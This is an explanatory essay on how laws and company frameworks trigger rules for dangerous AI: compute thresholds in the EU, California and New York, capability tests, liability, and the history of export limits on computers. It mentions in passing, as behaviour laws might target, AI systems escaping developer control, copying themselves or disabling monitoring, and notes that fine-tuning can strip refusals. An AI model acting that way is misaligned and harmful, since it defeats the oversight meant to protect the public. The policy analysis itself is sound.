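# Regulating dangerous AI by capability thresholds or by prohibited behaviours

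## What a rule on dangerous AI can be tied to

Governments and companies regulate dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) to stop it from causing large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or escaping its developer's control. Every such law, treaty or commitment needs a trigger, a fact that brings the rule into force. The trigger may be a fact about the system, such as the amount of computation used to develop it or its score on a test of dangerous skills. It may also be an act by the system or by the people who build and use it. The trigger determines who must comply, when the duty begins and what an inspector or court must establish.

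By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had put forward three proposals on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but they use different triggers for developers' duties. The July version of the FRONTIER Act covers any developer whose model took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, uses several triggers. It would let a government testing body limit what goes into a model or how fast capabilities grow, let the Commerce Secretary stop a release that seems unacceptably dangerous,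 and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has offered Congress a draft with another trigger. According to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026), the government could block a model that poses a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

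### The chain from inputs to harm

These proposals apply to different points on one causal chain. The chain begins with inputs, which are chips, data and training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training). Training produces capability, which is what the system can do. Propensity is how likely the system is to do something it can do. Behaviour is what it actually does, and harm is the injury or damage that results. For example, a model might be very good at finding flaws in hospital software (capability) but refuse almost every request to exploit them (low propensity). If it did break into a hospital's network, that would be behaviour, and the resulting equipment failure would be harm.

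A rule can attach at any of these links, and ordinary law has examples at each.

| Link | Possible trigger for an AI rule | Everyday legal parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The size of a training run | Possessing explosives without a licence |
| Capability | A score on a test of a dangerous skill | Selling a toy with too much lead in it |
| Propensity | How often a system attempts a forbidden act under test | Keeping a dog with a history of biting |
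| Behaviour | The forbidden act | Driving through a red light, even on an empty road |
| Harm | Deaths or damage above a stated size | Causing a death by careless driving |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and puts heavier duties on whoever exceeds it. It gives the example of US law, which limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for children aged 12 and under. The lead limit works well because laboratories can measure lead directly and doctors understand what it does to children. AI rules rarely have both advantages, because each step between what can be measured and the harm is uncertain.

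Regulators came to rely on "scaling laws", the observed patterns by which more computing power and data yield a more capable model, to predict roughly what a model could do from those inputs. This approach assumes that new capabilities come mainly from ever larger runs of pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that events had already undermined that assumption. If developers find other ways to improve a model, the size of its pretraining run becomes a poorer guide to what it can do.

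The link between capability and harm is no more certain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and work back to the level of ability that would produce it. The calculation has to include the conditions of release, because a model that anyone can download and alter can pose a much larger risk than one with the same test score that its developer serves to screened customers. The paper arrives at a minimum threshold for cyberattacks, though with large uncertainties, and finds even less data on biological weapons. Most thresholds now in use don't include such a calculation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes existing thresholds and red lines, including those that the Global Call for AI Red Lines campaigns for, as largely qualitative or based on capability.

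### Whose behaviour

In debates about AI law, "behaviour" can mean the conduct of an AI system, of its user, or of a developer or state, and a rule that suits one may do nothing about the others. An AI system might copy itself to an outside server with no instruction to do so. A user might have a harmless-looking model write ten thousand fraudulent letters. A company might release a model without testing it, or a government might refuse to admit inspectors.

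Courts cannot fine or imprison software, so a ban on something an AI system does has to become a duty on a person or company. The SAFE AI Act draft places that duty on the developer. A rule about users leaves the developer out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of people using AI agents to commit 10,000 successful frauds in one day. If the law covered only uses, the police would have to pursue each fraud, and the developer whose model made them all possible might face no consequences. The paper allows for rules on use but argues against relying on them alone, because the developer, the only party able to change the model, would then have little legal reason to do so.

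Rules on developers' conduct can apply long before an AI system does anything wrong. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a lawyer notes that European data protection law already lets regulators fine a company for inadequate security, whether or not anyone has broken in. US export control law makes it an offence to supply restricted software without a licence, whatever the supplier intended. States can also pursue rules on conduct when they cannot agree on definitions. Diplomats who had never agreed on what a space weapon is turned to norms for what states do in orbit.

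### False alarms and misses

Any trigger will misclassify some cases. A rule is over-inclusive if it catches harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses dangerous ones. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose that developers release 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. A compute threshold that flags 12 models, including 4 of the dangerous ones, produces 8 false alarms and 1 miss. If the regulator lowers the threshold until it flags 30 models, including all 5 dangerous ones, there are no misses but 25 false alarms.

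The lower threshold catches one more dangerous model but raises 17 more false alarms. It is worth having if one miss does more harm than 17 false alarms, which depends on what happens to a flagged model. If the developer only has to run an extra round of tests at $5 million, the 17 additional false alarms cost $85 million, far less than a billion-dollar accident. If the model is banned outright, each false alarm deprives society of a useful and harmless product, and the same threshold could do more harm than good. A low threshold therefore suits a light duty better than a heavy one. Real regulators also don't know which 5 models are dangerous, so they can't check their threshold against them.

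Adjusting a capability threshold does not fix every error. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that a system trained on certain kinds of data might have dangerous abilities in one area yet score poorly on general tests. A modest model built for biology could be such a system. If a regulator lowered a general threshold far enough to include it, the rule would cover a great many harmless systems too, so only a different measure would help. Behavioural rules can also cover harmless cases and miss dangerous ones. A ban on AI systems copying themselves could cover a routine backup, and it could miss a system that persuades an employee to make the copy.

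### Precise rules and open standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, from a standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) explained that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write because somebody must work out the right answer in advance, while standards take more work to use because each driver has to guess what a court will think reasonable and each court has to decide afresh. Rules are therefore more efficient where the same situation comes up often, and standards where situations are rare and varied.

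On this reasoning, the conduct of millions of AI users calls for rules. The choice is less clear for training the largest models, since only a few companies do it and each new model differs from the last, which favours standards. But a standard that a court applies only after the fact is of little use against harm that nobody can undo. An official could instead apply an open standard before the act, as the Commerce Secretary would when deciding whether a model seems too dangerous to release. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, also separates timing from precision, meaning how finely a law distinguishes one kind of conduct from another. The distinction matters for the Anthropic draft. Its figures of 50 people and $1 billion are exact, but an official would still need a great deal of judgement to decide whether an unreleased model poses a risk of that size.

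Another drawback of a precise rule is that companies can see exactly where the line is. *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, the lawyer's essay on banning AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work), compares the likely result to tax avoidance, where multinationals obey the letter of the law and still achieve most of what it was meant to prevent. The essay's remedy is a more exact threshold with heavier penalties. A reader in Tokyo disagreed in a reply. In this reader's experience, Japan's tax authority deters such manoeuvres by keeping its lines deliberately vague and reserving the right to treat a breach of the law's spirit as a breach of the law. This depends, as the reader conceded, on a professional agency that companies trust not to abuse its discretion, and an agency new to AI would have to earn that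 trust.

### Control before harm and liability after it

The state can impose safety requirements in advance, or it can let people act and make them pay for any harm they cause. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine which works better: whether the state or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

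A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts most of this into a short calculation. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm if the accident happens. The best level of care for society is the one that makes the total cost, *x + p(x)h*, as small as possible. A company that faces only liability minimises something else:

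*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

Here *q* is the chance that victims sue successfully and *y* is the value of everything the company owns, which is the most it can pay out. Suppose an AI accident would do $100 billion of damage, the developer has assets of $10 billion, and the chance of a successful suit is one half. The developer will take as much care as if the damage were $5 billion, a twentieth of the actual damage.

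Regulation avoids this problem, but Shavell's regulator does not know how much harm each company could do and must set one standard for all. The best single standard is the level of care right for the average company, so companies with below-average risks take too much care and those with above-average risks take too little. Combining regulation with liability is often best, because liability pushes the riskier companies beyond the required minimum, which lets the regulator set that minimum lower. When *q* or *y* is very small, however, liability gives no company a reason to exceed the standard, and regulation alone does just as well.

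For catastrophic AI risk, this favours control in advance, since the damage could exceed what any company owns. On the other side, developers usually know their own systems better than officials do, and *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* observes that lawsuits can be cheaper for very improbable events, because the state does not have to write and enforce regulations for accidents that seldom happen. Catastrophes are improbable, but their size seems to matter more here, because the saving on administration is small next to a harm that nobody can compensate.

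Liability can still influence decisions before an accident, because people fear having to pay. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, relies on this in a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, meaning that victims would not have to prove carelessness. The institute expects the bill to give developers a strong incentive to make models safe before release. In Shavell's terms, strict liability would raise *q*, because victims would have less to prove, but it would not change *y*.

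### Acting early on a proxy or late on the thing itself

A trigger near the start of the chain gives the regulator time. Bommasani and colleagues call the point at which a quantity first becomes measurable its "determination time". A developer can estimate training compute when it budgets for training, before training starts. It can learn test results only once the model exists, and nobody can count users or injuries until the model is in use. This limits what a law can require, because a developer who learns after release that a law covers its model can no longer change how it chose the training data. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute as the main trigger for a pause in AI development, partly for this reason and partly because tests cover only the dangers that testers have thought of. The paper accepts that compute is an indirect proxy and would use test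 results to adjust the threshold over time.

Early triggers can be harder to verify. Outsiders can repeat a capability test, as Bommasani and colleagues note, but checking a claim about training compute may require monitoring the developer's machines. They also note that an earlier AI law in New York left companies to decide for themselves whether it covered them, and that many did nothing.

A trigger near the end of the chain targets what people fear and spares systems that never misbehave, but it may come too late. The lawyer's essay makes this objection to proposals to ban "whatever AI could cause human extinction", since nobody would be left to enforce the law once someone had broken it. The essay recommends the method of nuclear agreements, which set limits at measurable precursors such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Limits for AI are somewhat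 harder to set than this comparison suggests. Physics fixes roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the computing power needed for a given ability falls as researchers find better methods, so a compute limit that is right one year may be too loose the next.

A rule on behaviour can also apply before a catastrophe. Drink-driving laws punish an act that usually causes no accident, and a law could likewise forbid developers to let an AI system copy itself or disable its monitoring, even if no damage follows. The protection such a rule gives depends on the time between the first forbidden act and the harm. A developer may have weeks to respond after catching a model trying to copy itself in a sealed test, but only minutes if it learns of the attempt from a cyberattack already under way.

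## Limits set by training compute

Several laws use training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), as their trigger. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with fractional parts.

### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate of training compute uses the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text that the model processes in training.

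*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 (2024) on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (70×10⁹) × (15×10¹²), or 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is 63% of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. Later that year Meta trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, using about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP. This is nearly four times the EU threshold but well below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Meta would have had to train the larger model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

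Many newer models use only some of their parameters on each token, and only those count towards training compute. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, roughly half as many as the much smaller Llama model.

Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the time they run. For example, 10,000 chips with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5×10²⁵ operations. Developers often keep these details private, so many published totals are outsiders' estimates.

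### The lines in law in December 2026

| Rule | Line (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Above 10²⁵, as a presumption | Applies; enforceable since August 2026 |
| European Commission guidelines, general-purpose models | Above 10²³, plus certain types of output | Guidance since July 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
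| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10²⁶, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Revoked in January 2025 |

The EU's legal test is based on capability. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that condition or learning that it will. The developer may then argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk, but the classification stands if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, so the threshold mainly determines who bears the burden of proof.

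Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. Experts and EU governments had urged a change, but the Commission had not committed to one by April, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The EU amended the Act in May, but the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) describes those amendments as a response to problems such as missing technical standards. The 10²⁵ figure therefore appears to be still in use.

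A lower threshold helps determine which models count as general-purpose and so carry the Act's lighter duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets it at 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate text, speech, images or video, though not as an absolute rule. It describes this as the typical amount of compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula, a model of that size would reach 10²³ FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

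Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original's training compute for the modification is an indication of such a change. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations instead. Out-Law News reported that when the EU's AI Office drafted this rule, it assumed that no existing modification was big enough to make anyone the provider of a systemic-risk model.

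For the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, one third of the original training compute is about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of that compute. The one-third test therefore misses one of the least compute-intensive ways to make a model more dangerous. The Commission could still act, because it judges significance case by case, as Technology's Legal Edge notes.

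California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained on a broad dataset, for general use, with more than 10²⁶ operations, and this definition contains no rebuttable presumption. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past this threshold, and the heaviest duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

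When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, it applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul objected that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, which the New York State Senate publishes, copies California's 10²⁶ threshold, counting rule and revenue test.

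Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

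### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute was the best available measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability and regulators can measure it cheaply and early. They did not think compute should determine which safety measures a developer must take.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, makes the same case. Training any model requires compute, and two engineers with the same records should calculate nearly the same total. A test score depends much more on who designs the test and how hard they try to draw out the model's abilities. The developer also knows the planned total before training, and outsiders with access to the records or the data centre can check the actual total afterwards.

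A high compute threshold also exempts universities, small companies and hobbyists without the law having to list them, because training a leading model requires specialised chips and costs many millions of dollars. A capability threshold would require every developer to run at least some tests to find out whether the law applied to it. If the threshold is instead 10²⁶ operations, a start-up that has spent $200,000 on training knows that it is far below it.

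The article acknowledges an important gap in the argument. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors quite smoothly, but practical abilities can improve suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2×10²² FLOP, when their scores rose sharply. Some researchers attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Either way, a regulator cannot tell from total training compute which dangerous skills a model has, but can use it as a reason to look for them.

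### Where compute and danger come apart

Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the compute thresholds governments had adopted were short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her evidence included small models that outperformed much larger ones released only a year or so earlier. If governments did use compute thresholds, she wanted them to change as the field does and to be combined with other measures of risk.

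Better algorithms are the main reason for that change. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research in which algorithmic improvements in language models had the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023. If algorithms have kept improving at that rate for the three years since, a developer could now use about 6×10²³ FLOP, a sixteenth as much, to match the ability of a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP then.

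That rate may not apply to every developer. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, equivalent to the same nine-month doubling. When they tested important innovations on small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Algorithmic progress for small models was therefore much slower than the estimate suggests, which somewhat reduces the concern about models far below the compute threshold.

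Models just below the threshold are a bigger concern. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on DeepSeek-V3. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the best reasoning models, on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek-V3's main training run used only a third of 10²⁵ operations. Unless the further training that produced R1 tripled the total, the European presumption would not have covered one of the strongest models of its day.

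More models pass each threshold as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* counts two models above 10²³ in 2017 and more than 200 at the time of writing. The research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵ by June 2025, and it estimates that xAI's Grok 3 became the first to pass 10²⁶ in February 2025. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold within months. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶.

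A fixed compute threshold can thus become too high for one purpose and too low for another. As algorithms improve, models below the threshold can gain a particular dangerous skill, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, so a regulator concerned about that skill should lower the threshold. A regulator concerned about unknown abilities in the most advanced models should instead raise it, because it will soon cover many models that are no longer advanced. The EU's instruction to reflect the state of the art favours the aim of regulating the most advanced models.

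Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", is a way to gain ability with less compute. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter student on 10 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 1.8×10²¹ FLOP on top of the student's earlier training, less than a five-thousandth of the European threshold. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that the European total includes compute used to generate synthetic data (training material written by another model), so it may include the compute used to produce the teacher's answers. But producing those answers takes far less compute than training the teacher did, so counting it would seldom push a small student over the threshold. New York's 2025 bill, in the version on the New York State Senate website, explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model. The 2026 amendments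 dropped that clause when they adopted California's definition.

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that many methods for doing this match the gain from a fivefold increase in training compute, and a few match the gain from more than a twentyfold increase, while using far less compute. California and the EU count the compute used for further training toward their thresholds, but neither counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model can often do better by reasoning at length or by making many attempts and keeping the best one, and a user can arrange this without the developer's help.

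Adding the compute used to run a model to its training total would not help much. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model that makes 10,000 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, uses about 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP. This is roughly a 700,000th of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but the extra attempts could turn a failed cyberattack into a successful one. To control this, a regulator would need a separate limit on the compute used to run models, which would apply to customers as well as developers.

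Some dangerous models need little compute to train. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a drug discovery program. When researchers had it search for toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover specialised biological models with its 10²³ threshold, but according to the article, the compute needed in some fields may be too low for any practical threshold. The laws in force in the EU, California and New York cover only models with general uses, so a purely biological model would fall outside them however much compute its training used.

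Counting training compute leaves room for error and evasion. According to the article, there is no agreed standard for measuring it, and published estimates usually include only the final pretraining run. Suppose a company spends 8×10²⁵ FLOP on that run and 3×10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. The model is under California's threshold by the usual convention but over it by the method in SB 53. The EU also counts compute used to generate synthetic data, which California's text does not mention. A company could try to stay under a threshold by moving work into a stage that the law leaves out, or by having separate firms train parts of a system and combine them later. No court has yet interpreted the wording that determines whether the separate totals are added together.

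### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds accept most of this. They reply that compute should be used only to select models for closer examination, which would then rely on tests and judgement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* calls the threshold a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny, and recommends a mechanism for updating it.

The filter argument is a good answer to the problem of false alarms, which do little harm when crossing the line leads only to a report and some tests. It works less well for dangerous models that never reach the line, because nobody examines them. The EU partly remedies this by letting the Commission designate such models, although the Commission must first learn that they exist. The definitions in California and New York contain no such power. The argument is also weaker for a law that bans models outright above a certain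 total of training compute, because no second stage corrects the filter's mistakes.

Supporters can also point out that new abilities usually appear first in the largest models. Watching those models gives governments and companies time to prepare defences before smaller developers catch up. A compute threshold gives them less time when algorithms are improving quickly.

### An earlier attempt: export limits on fast computers

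For much of the 1990s, the United States regulated another dual-use technology, fast computers, by the number of operations they could perform. It restricted their export because foreign governments could use them to design weapons and break codes. The Commerce Department rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, and exporters needed a licence for machines above a set figure. From January 1996 the limits depended on the buyer's country. Exporters needed no licence to sell to Western Europe or Japan, while the government banned nearly all sales to countries such as Iran and Libya. For a middle group that included China, Russia, India and Israel, the limit was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones.

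Ordinary machines exceeded the limits within four years. *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, listed the chips then on sale. A single Motorola G4, the chip in Apple's new desktop computers, scored 2,469 MTOPS, above the military limit. A machine with eight Intel processors reached 8,983 MTOPS, above the civilian limit.

The government responded by raising the limits. The civilian limit for the middle group rose to 12,300 in July 1999 and then to 20,000. In August 2000 President Clinton replaced both limits with a single one of 28,000. It had reached 85,000 by January 2002, when President Bush announced an increase to 190,000 (GAO, *Export Controls*, 2002). The civilian limit had risen 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months.

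These increases did not mean that the computers had become less dangerous. In 1999 the White House concluded that computers at any level of performance could have significant military uses. It set the new limits at the point where computers had become too common to control, and acknowledged that it would otherwise have wanted to restrict some of their uses, such as designing advanced aircraft. Auditors criticised the White House for not assessing how the change would affect national security. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) repeated the criticism and found that the latest justification to Congress covered only 22 of 172 known military applications.

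The 2000 audit also called the whole system ineffective, because buyers could link many unrestricted computers into a cluster. Engineers had already used readily available parts to build clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. A research centre in India, which was subject to that limit, also had a cluster made from such parts. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, cautioned that clusters were harder to run than to build, so the limits may still have caused some inconvenience.

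GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explained that the unit, MTOPS, measured a machine's raw speed rather than its performance on a given task. By 2000, government experts and the industry agreed that the measure was out of date. It relied heavily on processor speed and neglected how fast the machine could fetch data from memory, so two computers of equal practical power could receive different ratings. The Commerce Department replaced it in 2006.

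AI thresholds avoid the clustering problem because they count all the operations that go into a model, however many machines perform them. Like the export limits, though, they set a fixed number in a fast-moving field. The export limits show that governments tend to resolve this difficulty by giving less weight to the remaining danger than to the effect on ordinary products. Companies complain when a limit starts to cover such products, and officials can easily count how many it covers, while the danger is much harder to measure.

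The threshold could instead be set relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold at a tenth of that run's compute would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, which a small regulator could manage. Older models would automatically fall below the threshold as the largest runs grew. That suits a law meant to find unknown abilities in the newest systems. For a known danger such as help with biological weapons, it would repeat the mistake of the export limits, because a model that could give such help in 2026 could still give it in 2028.

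## Thresholds set by testing what a model can do

A regulator worried about biological weapons can test whether a model could help make them, instead of inferring this from the size of its training run. Compute can serve as a first filter, but the heavier duties depend on a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability judged by tests. AI companies wrote most of the thresholds now in use. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers promised to publish policies for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve policies published by then. These policies, called frontier safety frameworks, now have some legal force. California requires large developers to publish one and can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

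### One threshold from wording to safeguards

One example is Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It addresses the threat from a well-funded group that can buy equipment and hire scientists but lacks the few specialists able to design and deploy such a weapon. A model that could replace those specialists would remove the group's main obstacle. Anthropic also has a lower threshold for known weapons, and it treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached that one, according to the model's system card (2026), a report on its testing.

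Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 in May 2026. The earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new version, a model crosses the threshold if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic called this a clarification, but wrote in its list of policy versions that the change "revises" the threshold to fit the threat better. A model that makes an expert team much faster without replacing its best members might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one. The change took effect two days before Anthropic released the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.8.

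Anthropic uses automated tests and studies involving people to find out whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed them up. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, examined how the company did this for one of its strongest models. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026 and required the model to design RNA sequences. They also noted that Anthropic relies on labour-intensive evaluations, which are hard to repeat for each new version of a model.

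A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to bring out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on questions about them, whatever it knows, so testers often use a version that doesn't refuse. They may also give the model software tools and several attempts at each task. The aim is to match what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for its account of elicitation, Anthropic and Microsoft 75%, and five of the twelve companies zero.

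No single test result marks the CB-2 line, so Anthropic has to weigh the evidence as a whole. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the line and, in November 2026, that Mythos 5.2 had not either. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Anthropic can assess a weaker model by comparing it with a stronger one. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Sonnet 5 fell below a different threshold, for automated AI research, because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. This saves work, but any mistake in assessing the stronger model carries over to the weaker one.

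According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promises at least its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections once a model reaches either chemical and biological threshold. These include limits on access, security controls, and classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. On this account, models that have reached the lower threshold already need ASL-3 protections, so crossing the higher one, CB-2, would not by itself oblige Anthropic to add any.

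The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* tied release more closely to the thresholds by allowing the company to release a model only if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were already in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends to the whole industry. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* reports that the company admitted then that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* adds that Anthropic was especially uncertain about measuring abilities in biology.

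### Few thresholds contain a number

Stelling and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight companies scored 10% or less on quantified capability thresholds. Most wrote of "meaningful uplift", for example, without explaining how much extra help to an attacker would be meaningful.

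Companies were even vaguer about safeguards. None scored above 10% on setting measurable targets for its protections against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around a model's refusals. No company stated how much risk it would accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not specify what probability of such harm would be too high.

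One of OpenAI's thresholds, for AI that improves AI, is much more exact. A model crosses it if, for several months in a row, it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Exact thresholds have a drawback for the company that writes them. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, released in August 2025, did not. Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests.

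The researchers graded what companies had written, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. They deliberately chose a demanding standard, and they assessed Anthropic's policy as it stood before version 3.0. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Even so, a company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, three times the median, which suggests that much of the vagueness was avoidable.

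The thresholds for cyberattacks illustrate this vagueness. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out the companies' wording side by side. The table paraphrases five examples.

| Company | A model crosses the line if it | What a tester would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Google | helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much help is enough, and what counts as severe |
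| Amazon | gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding valuable new flaws and automating attacks on them | How much help is material |
| OpenAI ("High" level) | automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automates the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Which targets are reasonably hardened |
| Magic | cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | What the attack would have cost without the model |
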